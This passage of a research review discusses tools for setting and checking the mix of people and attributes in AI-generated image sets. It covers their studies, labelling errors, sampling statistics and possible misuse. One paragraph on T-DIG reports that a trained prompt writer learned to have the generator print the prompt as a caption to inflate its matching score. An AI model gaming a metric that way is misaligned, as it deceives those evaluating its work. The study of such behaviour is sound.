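The difference in span is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers generated extra pictures to bring each person's total to fifty, so the score reflects the settings people chose more than the few pictures they saw.

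The result for time is weaker. Its p-value of .019 is above the researchers' own threshold of .01, although they still report it as a gain in engagement. They assumed that inspired people would spend longer and frustrated people would give up. Some participants did give up on the prompt box early, but extra minutes can also mean that a tool is slow or takes effort to learn. The number of rounds was about the same, so people spent more time on each round with Varif.ai.

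The participants had a median age of 23. Nine had never used an image generator, and the rest had used one only a few times. An experienced user might have known how to get more variety from the prompt box, for example by writing a separate prompt for each picture. The study shows that the tool helps beginners, but not how much it would help a professional illustrator.

Participants then did two more tasks with Varif.ai. When the instructions named the attributes to vary, such as gender, race, environment and image style, average span rose from 0.66 to 0.80. One participant said it hadn't occurred to them to change the background of the doctors. Practice may explain part of the increase, since everyone did the open-ended task first. But the increase also suggests that people with sliders still overlook some attributes unless told to vary them.

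The last task specified exact shares, such as 75% women and 25% men, with a third of the doctors Black, a third Asian and a third white. The researchers scored how closely each set matched the target. The average score was 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the open-ended task, in which participants had not seen the target. The difference was statistically reliable but modest. People also had to type more, because they kept only 57% of the labels that the language model proposed, compared with 86% in the earlier tasks.

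### Comparison with automatic variety

A user who only wants variety may not need sliders. Michelessa and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Promptist, a program that rewrites prompts, for fifty diverse prompts each about doctors, birds and cars, then gave the prompts to SDXL Lightning, the same model that Varif.ai uses. The resulting image sets had a larger span than most Varif.ai users' sets. A few users achieved a larger span for doctors and birds, but none did for cars.

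The automatic sets matched a particular target less closely than Varif.ai's did, especially for doctors and cars. For this comparison, the researchers took the three attributes that participants had chosen most often in each scenario, gave each attribute five labels, and set equal shares as the target. The first author then labelled the pictures by hand. The automatic sets of doctors averaged only 0.37 on the matching score.

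This comparison strongly favours Varif.ai, because its prompts contained the target labels, while GPT-4o and Promptist received only a general request for diverse prompts. In a fairer test, GPT-4o would get the same list of labels and shares, and it would probably do much better, since writing two prompts for each of five labels is easy for a language model. The results also don't apply to GPT-4o's own image generator, because GPT-4o only wrote the prompts.

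Language models can write varied prompts as well as most people can. A tool like Varif.ai has the advantage of letting users set a specific target and see from a chart whether the pictures seem to match it.

### Counting down to a target

In *DebiasPI*, Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of quota with DALL·E 3, which they could access only through prompts. They had in mind a newspaper editor who needs a varied set of pictures and can't retrain a commercial model. Their program starts with a count for each label, such as 25 men and 25 women. It prompts the model to choose a label and draw a matching picture, then subtracts one from that label's count. It removes a label when its count reaches zero and stops when no labels are left.

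The researchers used 200 invented headlines about people who had become successful, such as a school janitor who becomes a superintendent. Given only the headlines, DALL·E 3 drew men in 98.5% of the pictures. The share of men was 71% when the prompt also listed "male" and "female" as options, and 56% when it specified 50% of each. If men and women were equally likely to be drawn, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so specifying the shares came close to working for gender. It worked less well for a list of nine racial groups, as Indigenous people, Southeast Asians and Pacific Islanders still appeared too rarely. With the count switched on, each group appeared in five or six pictures in a set of fifty.

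The program can get a picture's label from the image model or from a separate classifier. If it uses the image model's labels, the counts will always reach the target, even if the pictures don't. Bonna and colleagues used a classifier to confirm the result for a set with 45 women and 5 men. But they describe classifiers only for gender, age and skin tone, so the even split between racial groups may be based on the image model's labels.

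Skin tone was the hardest attribute to control. Even with a target heavily skewed towards light skin, DALL·E 3 produced none of the four lightest shades on a ten-step scale. When the researchers balanced race instead, all the skin tones were medium brown. So a set of images can meet its target for one attribute while becoming less varied in a related one.

Bonna and colleagues also asked for a set in which 90% of the people were white. They got 40 out of 50 (80%) but describe the target as exactly met. Since the program runs until every count reaches zero, the counts they entered probably added up to 80%.

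The model first uses up the labels it is most likely to pick, so someone who stops halfway through the pictures gets a skewed set. Splitting the job into small batches, each with its own label counts, reduces this problem.

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) describes a loop that needs less input from the user. A language model proposes rewrites of a prompt, using a database of about 1,200 facts about culture and bias. The program accepts a rewrite only if it makes the pictures fairer by a numerical measure and stays close enough in meaning to the original prompt. This automates both checking and adjusting the pictures, but it works towards a measure of fairness rather than a mix the user has set.

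### Generating more and keeping some

Another way to reach a target is to leave the prompt alone, generate more pictures than necessary and keep a selection that matches. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, worked out how many pictures this takes. If a label has share p in the generator's output, a user who wants n pictures with that label needs on average

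n / p draws

Getting ten pictures with a label that appears in 5% of the generator's output therefore takes about 200 draws. The number varies a lot between attempts, with a standard deviation of about 62. If the user wants several labels, the number of draws depends mostly on the label that is rarest relative to its target. The table applies the formula to shares from audits described earlier.

| Pictures wanted | Share in the default output | Average draws for ten |
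|---|---|---|
| Women, at GPT-4o's average for individuals | 21% | 48 |
| Any label with a 5% share | 5% | 200 |
| Female CEOs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3% | 333 |
| Young Black women, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.6% | 1,667 |

Khanuja and colleagues report that generating four pictures with Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 takes 5 to 11 seconds on a data-centre chip. At that speed, 200 pictures would take about four to nine minutes, which may be acceptable for a textbook publisher but not for someone who wants a page of ideas right away.

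Selection also can't supply pictures that the generator never produces. Jiang and colleagues asked a model called HiDream for 1,000 headshots of healthcare workers without mentioning gender, age or race. Only three of the 16 possible combinations of these traits appeared, all of them young women. With no men in 1,000 pictures, the true share of men is probably below 0.3%, so getting ten men would take more than 3,000 pictures.

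Naming the combination in the prompt worked far better. HiDream then drew all 16 combinations, and 97.4% of the pictures matched the request. For a portrait of one person, users can usually get the combination they want by asking for it in the prompt.

Selection becomes more useful when the generator often gets the request wrong. The researchers asked HiDream for groups of three healthcare workers with a specified make-up, such as two women and one man, of whom one was white, one Black and one Asian, and two were young. While 22% of the pictures matched their own request, 62% matched one of the eight group compositions on the researchers' list, so a picture that was wrong for one request could be used for another. With this method, the researchers needed about 590 draws on average to get fifty pictures with almost the right distribution.

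The selected pictures are a representative sample of what the model draws for each label, so they keep whatever variety the model has within a group, but also any stereotypes. If all the women a generator draws are young, choosing more of its pictures of women won't add any older ones.

Selecting for general variety has a similar limit. Khanuja and colleagues tested a method that starts with 128 candidates, discards weak ones along the way and keeps four. It used 3.3 to 21.9 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. On their scale from 0 to 1, it raised variety in the attribute users had named by only 0.03 to 0.05. Their own method, which writes new prompts about that attribute, raised it by 0.14 to 0.26.

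### When quotas are the wrong choice

Jiang and colleagues deliberately keep some chance variation in their results. To return ten people with equal shares of men and women, their program first chooses "man" or "woman" at random ten times, which might give seven women and three men. It then generates pictures until it has that mix. A designer would probably prefer five of each, but exact quotas can distort some statistics.

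Face-recognition software sometimes mistakes two people for the same person, much more often when they share a gender, age group and race. The measured error rate therefore depends on how many pairs of faces in the test set come from the same group. If fifty faces are spread as evenly as possible over 16 groups, about 4.4% of all pairs do. With random draws, the average is 6.25%. In the HiDream pictures, a set with matched proportions gave an error rate of 4.7%, although the correct figure for the target population was 6.4%. The researchers' selection method gave 6.1%. A tool for both designers and statisticians should therefore offer both quotas and random draws.

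### Newer interfaces

Some tools focus on checking images, such as Vipera (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2025), which is for people who audit image generators. The user adds an attribute to a diagram of the scene, for example "gender" under "doctor". A language model that can process images then labels each one, and a bar chart of the results appears in the diagram. Users can correct wrong labels by hand. The program also suggests things to check. It might show two pictures in which only one doctor has a stethoscope, or propose replacing "doctor" with "nurse" and repeating the checks.

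Twenty-four people with some experience of auditing tried Vipera and simpler versions of it. They examined more prompts, images and attributes when they had the diagram and the suggestions. But everyone used the simplest version first and the full version last, so practice may account for part of the increase. Huang and colleagues chose this order because they worried that people who had already seen the full version would judge the simpler ones by what was missing.

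*Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo et al., 2025) describes ViBEx, a tool that uses CLIP for quick, approximate checks. ViBEx can plot two concepts against each other, which helps users find missing combinations that separate charts would not show. In four interviews, experts on AI and ethics used it to find biases that earlier research had not described.

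Other tools help users who don't know what to vary. *POET* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with ten pictures and searches for words that CLIP matches to all of them. For "An ancient artist is composing a piece of work", the search produced "considering experienced beard apostle writing". Though ungrammatical, this phrase shows that the model kept drawing a bearded old man writing. GPT-4o then writes prompts that change these shared features, such as one with a young male sculptor.

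POET raised the average difference between pictures from 0.24 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of that gain came from having a language model vary the prompt, since the score was 0.41 without the search for shared features. In a study with 28 people, users saw more variety in the pictures and needed fewer prompts before they were satisfied. POET can also learn from the pictures a user likes and dislikes, which may save time but could gradually narrow the results to what the user already prefers.

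*PromptMap* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that helps people keep track of what they have tried. The tool shows prompts as a branching tree and can lay out different values of chosen attributes, such as subject and style, in a grid. A full grid of five subjects and four styles would have twenty pictures, one for each combination.

T-DIG, from Khanuja and colleagues, is the most recent of these tools. The user looks at a first set of pictures and describes in ordinary words what should vary. For the same picture of people at a table with laptops, one person asked for variation in the laptops and the camera angle, another for people doing different things, and a third for different ethnicities. The user also chooses whether the new set should have 2, 4, 8 or 16 pictures and uses a slider to set how strongly they should differ. A specially trained language model then writes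 a separate prompt for each picture or, if the user prefers, instructions for editing the existing ones.

When the researchers trained this model by rewarding only variety, the pictures became very different from each other but stopped matching the user's prompt. After they added a penalty for ignoring the prompt and another for long prompts, the model learned to make the generator print the user's prompt inside the picture as a caption, which raised the automatic score for matching it. A further penalty, based on a model of human preferences, fixed this.

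Fifty-eight people made 405 requests with T-DIG and rated the variety of the results 3.95 out of 5 on average. Eighty-nine percent found it more useful to ask for variations than to accept the first set. About half complained about the strength slider, which had too little effect at low settings and too much at high ones. Camera angles were also hard to change.

T-DIG has no chart of labels and no sliders for setting their shares, so users check the results by looking at the images. This suits someone who wants four different ideas better than someone who needs a hundred pictures in which 41% of the people are women.

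### Commercial products

Commercial image generators give users much less control over a set of images. Khanuja and colleagues note that platforms such as Midjourney and Adobe Firefly typically show four to eight images per prompt, but that the underlying models don't usually let users request a particular kind of variation. Users can choose the picture they like best or write another prompt.

The companies could add such controls without retraining their image models, because tools like Varif.ai and T-DIG change only the text the generator receives. Khanuja and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, using a prompt writer they had trained on Qwen-Image. On the scale from 0 to 1, variety in the requested attribute rose by 0.27 for OpenAI's model and 0.20 for Google's. When they gave the same instructions to the companies' own language models,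 GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, variety rose by 0.19 and 0.15, so ordinary chat models can already achieve much of this increase. Pictures made with the specially trained writer matched the original prompt slightly less well.

Users can set a quota without a special tool. A user who wants five female and five male doctors can request ten separate pictures and name the gender each time. Asking the generator to choose at random is less reliable. When Jiang and colleagues told HiDream to pick one of the 16 combinations at random before drawing each headshot, only five combinations appeared in 1,000 pictures, and every person was a woman.

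## How far a user's check can be trusted

According to premise 5 of the argument for user tools, people who can see and control the mix in a set of images can also correct it. This requires that the chart match the pictures, the set be large enough, the user think of the right attributes, and the controls change what the user meant to change. Any of these conditions can fail, and some failures are much easier to fix than others.

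### When the chart is wrong

A textile designer used Varif.ai to make pictures of colourful dancing frogs. The first set had too many green ones, so she evened out the colours and later made green a minority. In a later set, most of the frogs no longer looked green, but the chart still showed them as green. "Maybe it's because of the grass," she said. CLIP, the model that labels the pictures, compares each label with the whole picture, so a green background can make a red frog count as green.

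Michelessa and colleagues tested how much such errors matter. They chose 12 attributes, set equal shares for all the labels, generated 20 pictures per attribute and labelled every picture by hand. The chart showed a worse match with the target when CLIP was less accurate, with the matching score about 0.076 lower for each ten-percentage-point drop in accuracy (a slope of 0.76). When they computed the score from the hand labels instead, the slope was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. The pictures were therefore often close to the target even when the chart showed a poor match, although 12 attributes are too few to rule out a real effect on the pictures.

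The researchers suggest that these errors occur because the generator receives the label as part of a full prompt, but CLIP compares the finished picture with the label alone. Checking against the full prompt might reduce the errors. With the current check, a user who trusts the chart may change a set of images that didn't need correcting.

A simple example shows how labelling errors distort a chart. Suppose 10% of the pictures in a set show women. The labelling model recognises 80% of the women (its sensitivity) and 90% of the men (its specificity). The chart then shows

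0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.17

or 17% women, and more than half of the pictures it counts as women show men.

| True share of women | Share on the chart |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 73% |

These error rates pull every reading towards one third, so a very uneven set looks more mixed than it is. CLIP similarly understated racial imbalance in tests by Gaintseva and colleagues. In pictures from SDXL, the shares of five racial groups differed from equal by an average of 24 percentage points according to GPT-4o, but by only 14.5 points according to CLIP, which labelled many white people as Latino or Asian.

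If the error rates are known, a tool can correct the chart:

true share = (reading + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives 0.07/0.70, or 10%. But the rates depend on the generator. CLIP missed even more of the white people in SANA's pictures than in SDXL's, so someone would have to measure the rates again for each generator, and probably for each attribute.

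Correcting the chart also doesn't make it easier to pick the right pictures. In the example, only 47% of the pictures labelled as women show women, and 2% of the other pictures do too. Jiang and colleagues derive a general condition for reaching a target with an unreliable labelling model. Under that condition, someone who selects these pictures by label can get any true share of women between 2% and 47%, but can't reach half.

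The simplest safeguard is to look at the pictures, which is how the designer noticed the problem with her frogs. Varif.ai shows a picture's labels when the user points at it. Checking each picture this way works well for ten pictures but takes much longer for 200.

### Whether newer models label better

CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models that answer questions about pictures often label them more accurately. Gaintseva and colleagues had two people label 600 pictures and compared their labels with those from CLIP and GPT-4o. GPT-4o agreed with the two people 98% and 99% of the time on whether someone in an SDXL picture wore glasses, while CLIP agreed with them 68% and 69% of the time. Both models almost always agreed with them on gender.

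When two people and two models labelled race in SDXL's pictures, GPT-4o agreed with one person 95% of the time and with the other 83%, while CLIP agreed with each just over half the time. The two people agreed with each other only about 80% of the time, so a model's higher score may only mean that its labels match one person's judgments.

A check's accuracy depends as much on the list of labels as on the model. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 95% accuracy on race for CLIP, far better than in the test with SDXL. FairFace scored 96% on the same test and DeepFace 88%. The test's four racial categories left out Latino and Middle Eastern people, whom earlier studies had found hard to tell apart from other groups. The test pictures also came from prompts that named a race, which probably made the faces easier to classify.

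Accuracy falls as the number of categories increases. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, tested nine open models on about 2,000 photographs of real people, divided equally among seven racial groups. The best model matched the photographs' existing labels 69% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Those labels record how annotators saw the people rather than how the people identify. The models were fairly small, so the strongest commercial models may do better.

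All the models did poorly on Latino and Southeast Asian faces. MMaDA correctly identified none from either group when given only tightly cropped faces. Two versions of another model, LaViDa, made different mistakes even though they shared a training procedure. One labelled 84% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian, while the other tended to label them as Indian or white. Two tools could therefore show different charts for the same pictures, and a user who switches to a newer labelling model could mistake the effect of the switch for a change in the generator.

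Some models also relied on the background. MMaDA's recognition rate for East Asian faces was 24 percentage points higher when the photographs included more of the surroundings. This resembles the problem with the frogs, and it could mislead a user who wants to place people of every group in unexpected settings.

Large imbalances are visible despite such errors. Gupta and Brown found that DeepFace agreed with a human reviewer on gender in 48 of 50 generated pictures. They argue that ordinary mistakes can't explain why it classified 76.4% of the people in their study as men. If it mislabelled 4% of each gender, the true share of men would be higher, at about 79%. A chart of gender is therefore usually accurate enough to reveal a strong default, but a chart of seven racial groups may not show whether a small group is present.

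A second labelling model can help catch errors. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a generator trained to produce a better mix of pictures, as labelled by CLIP. Such training could teach the generator to make pictures that CLIP mislabels, so the researchers also checked the results with FairFace and a vision-language model. The three models' labels matched more often after training than before, which suggests that the improvement was not just due to CLIP's mislabelling.

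### What ten pictures can show

A small set of pictures gives only a rough idea of what a generator usually produces, even if the user labels every picture correctly. If eight of ten pictures of doctors show men, the generator's true share of men could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94% (a 95% confidence interval), so the user can't tell whether it is nearly balanced or draws almost only men.

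Rare labels are often missing from small sets of pictures by chance. A label with a true share of 10% is absent from 35% of ten-picture sets (0.9¹⁰). The user needs at least 29 pictures per set to bring that figure below 5%.

| True share of a label | Chance that ten pictures include none | Pictures needed to bring that below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
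| 1% | 90% | 299 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of pictures needed is about three divided by the share.

Checking more attributes makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a generator's pictures vary in four independent attributes, each with two equally likely labels. In a set of ten pictures, each attribute has an 11% chance of splitting 8 to 2 or worse, and the chance that at least one of the four does so is 37%. Participants in the Varif.ai study chose almost four attributes on average, so many users would see an imbalance that is only due to chance and might spend a round trying to fix it.

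Sampling error is a problem for anyone who wants to judge the generator or predict its next set, but it matters less to a user who only needs the ten pictures already made. An illustrator who wants five women and gets two knows that the set is wrong, whatever the generator would produce over a thousand attempts.

Larger sets are also practical. Michelessa and colleagues had three people generate 100 to 200 pictures with Varif.ai, which took less than 90 seconds. The participants reported no major difficulties, and some used the charts to find pictures with rare labels. But using more pictures reduces only chance errors. With the error rates in the earlier example, a set of a thousand pictures in which 10% show women would still appear to have about 17%.

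### Attributes nobody thinks to check

A chart shows only the attributes that someone has asked about. In the open-ended task with Varif.ai, participants each chose one to seven attributes, and apart from a few common ones, their choices differed widely. People given the doctor task mostly thought of gender, race and other social attributes, and only a few thought of the doctors' tools or medical specialties. Varif.ai has a button that suggests attributes, but some people in the earlier interviews did not use it even though they had trouble deciding what to vary.

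A language model's suggestions come from what it has learned about doctors in general, so they may miss the peculiar habits of one generator. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, look for rare attributes inside the generator instead. For each prompt, their method works like this:

1. The generator draws 5,000 pictures, and a program saves the numbers that pass through the middle of its network.
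2. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to rewrite those numbers as a list of features, most of which are zero for any one picture. A feature might stand for a beard or a framed portrait.
3. With a fresh set of 5,000 pictures, the program measures how often each feature is active, and how far the pictures with that feature are from the average picture in CLIP's embeddings.
4. It gives each feature a score, drops near-duplicates and keeps the highest-scoring features.
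5. GPT-5.2 looks at the pictures in which a feature is strongest and describes what they have in common.

The score is

s = d × (1 − ν)

where ν is how often the feature is active and d is its distance from the average, both scaled from 0 to 1. A distinctive feature with d = 0.8 scores 0.76 if ν is 0.05, but only 0.08 if ν is 0.9. Frequency alone isn't enough, because some rarely active features are just noise.

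The method found women in SDXL's images of doctors, but also doctors in framed portraits and doctors with a medical chart behind them. For the prompt "a photo of an assistant", it found cats and dogs, which few people would think to check for.

Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues also tested whether people could see that these attributes were rare. Twenty-five participants looked at Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures in sets of ten and counted how many pictures showed each of six attributes found for a profession. On average, an attribute appeared in 0.7 of ten pictures for CEOs, 1.2 for doctors and 2.6 for sheriffs.

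RAIGen finds only what the generator has already learned. The researchers warn that it can miss non-binary people and some cultural groups, because a generator may have no internal feature for them. A language model can suggest such groups from general knowledge, so the two approaches complement each other. RAIGen also needs access to the generator's network, so outsiders can't use it to test ChatGPT's image generator. It needs a new autoencoder for every prompt as well. A tool maker could run it for common prompts and offer the results as suggestions, but users would still have to decide whether a result such as framed portraits matters to them.

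The researchers also tested whether users could skip this search and ask for less of whatever dominates. With SDXL's ordinary settings, 95.6% of 500 doctors and 87.0% of 500 managers looked white. They then added a negative prompt, a list of things to avoid, which included "caucasian" and "european". In the next 500 pictures of each profession, the share of white people fell substantially and the share of Black people rose sharply, but the share of East Asian people rose only a little.

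If a user asks for less of the majority, the generator's tendencies therefore determine which minorities appear more often. Varif.ai's sliders partly avoid this, because the user sets a share for every label. But the share of any group that isn't on the list still depends on the generator's tendencies.

### Changes that bring others with them

Even a well-chosen change can affect more than the user intended. One Varif.ai user designing a poster of friends travelling in Scotland varied the weather and found that the landscapes changed too. She liked the result, but it would not have suited someone who needed the same hillside in sun and rain.

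Jiang and colleagues measured a similar effect in text. They had GPT-5.5 invent patients and aimed for equal numbers from four levels of neighbourhood disadvantage. When they selected patients to meet this target, the share living in places with especially heavy housing costs fell from 60% to between 35% and 41%, although they had set no target for housing costs. Similarly, balancing the race of people in pictures could change their clothes or surroundings, and the user would notice only by checking those too.

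Separate charts also say little about combinations. If a share a of the people are women and a share b are old, the share of old women can be anything between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

If 90% of the people pictured are women and 80% are old, at least 70% must be old women. If both shares are 50%, old women could make up anywhere from 0 to 50%. The range is widest when both charts are even, which is what users aim for when they press Varif.ai's button for equal shares. Varif.ai picks the gender and age labels for each prompt independently, so about a quarter of the prompts should then describe an old woman, but the pictures may not match the prompts.

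Michelessa and colleagues suggest charts that show how attributes are related, but warn that these could be too complicated for ordinary users. A simpler option is to combine two attributes into one, since users can type their own labels, such as "young woman", "old woman", "young man" and "old man". This works for two or three attributes with few labels each, but four attributes with five labels each would need 625 bars.

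### Reading race and gender from invented faces

Nobody can ask the people in generated pictures how they identify, so the label "Asian woman" can only mean that viewers would probably describe the person that way. That is enough for some purposes. For example, if the worry is what a girl will learn from pictures of surgeons, perceived gender is the relevant attribute, because she sees only how the surgeons look.

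One can still object to using such labels at all. They treat race as something that can be read from a face, although people with the same background can look very different. They also put every face into one of a fixed set of categories. A chart with bars only for men and women can show a perfect balance even if the images include no non-binary people, and it can count someone drawn as non-binary as a man or a woman.

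Human judgments support part of this objection. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) reports that two people who labelled figures in videos from OpenAI's Sora 2 agreed on gender every time but on race only 68% of the time, probably because many figures looked biracial or ethnically ambiguous. The researchers left race out of their analysis. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 pictures from the web and found that these labellers confused racial groups in much the same way as the software did. Gaintseva and colleagues let GPT-4o answer "uncertain" in their tests, and about a fifth of the pictures dropped out of the comparison on race because it did. A better labelling model can't resolve disagreement about what the categories mean.

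Software can measure skin tone without using racial categories, but this measurement also has problems. The Fitzpatrick scale was designed to describe how the skin of mostly white populations reacts to the sun. Balestri notes that lighting, cameras and backgrounds can shift a face's measured skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale, a newer alternative with ten steps. Blush can also affect the measurement, so a chart of skin tones may partly reflect makeup and lighting.

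A program can also compare pictures without labeling anyone's race. It generates pictures of people from prompts that mention many genders and ethnicities, sorts them into groups that look alike, and counts how many generated pictures of doctors fall into each group. One ethnicity can then appear in several groups with different hair and skin. But the groups reflect how the generator depicts each ethnicity, including stereotypes, and they are identified only by numbers, so few users could say what share of the pictures they want in each.

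Refusing to label has a drawback too. Without labels, Balestri could not have reported that Google's model drew no one whom the software classified as Black or Asian in 1,600 pictures. The case for labels is strongest for large sets and large differences, and weakest for a single face or a group that viewers often confuse with another. A tool could make these limits clearer by adding a bar for faces it can't classify and stating that its labels describe appearance.

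### Who uses the tool, and for what

A tool changes only the pictures its users generate, and everyone else still gets the developer's default. Even people who have learned to use one may not want to continue. At the end of the Varif.ai study, eight of the twenty participants took up an option to try the tool on a topic of their own, and they did so briefly. The participants had just spent most of an hour on assigned tasks, so this is weak evidence about long-term use, but it gives no reason to expect most people to check every set of pictures.

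Some users care about fairness without being told to. Two participants given the doctor task deliberately reduced the share of stereotypical doctors, one to "compensate for the stereotypical images". But people who have never noticed a stereotype have little reason to look for a tool that reveals it. A product could reach more of them by showing the chart automatically, though it would then label the race and gender of people in pictures for users who never asked for this.

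The same controls can exclude people. One of the designers wanted a way to remove buildings from her pictures, and Michelessa and colleagues suggest letting users set a label's share to zero. But an advertiser could use that setting to remove every Black person from a campaign. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues warn that tools for amplifying rare attributes could help people produce stereotyped or culturally harmful pictures.

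Sliders add little for an advertiser who wants to leave out a group, since typing "a white family" already has much the same effect. But they make it easier to exclude people from hundreds of pictures at once. A developer could stop users from setting any race or gender to zero, but that would also block a historically accurate picture of the founding fathers, and an advertiser could set the share to 1% instead. The settings don't show whether someone is illustrating a history book or choosing whom to leave out of an advertisement for flats.
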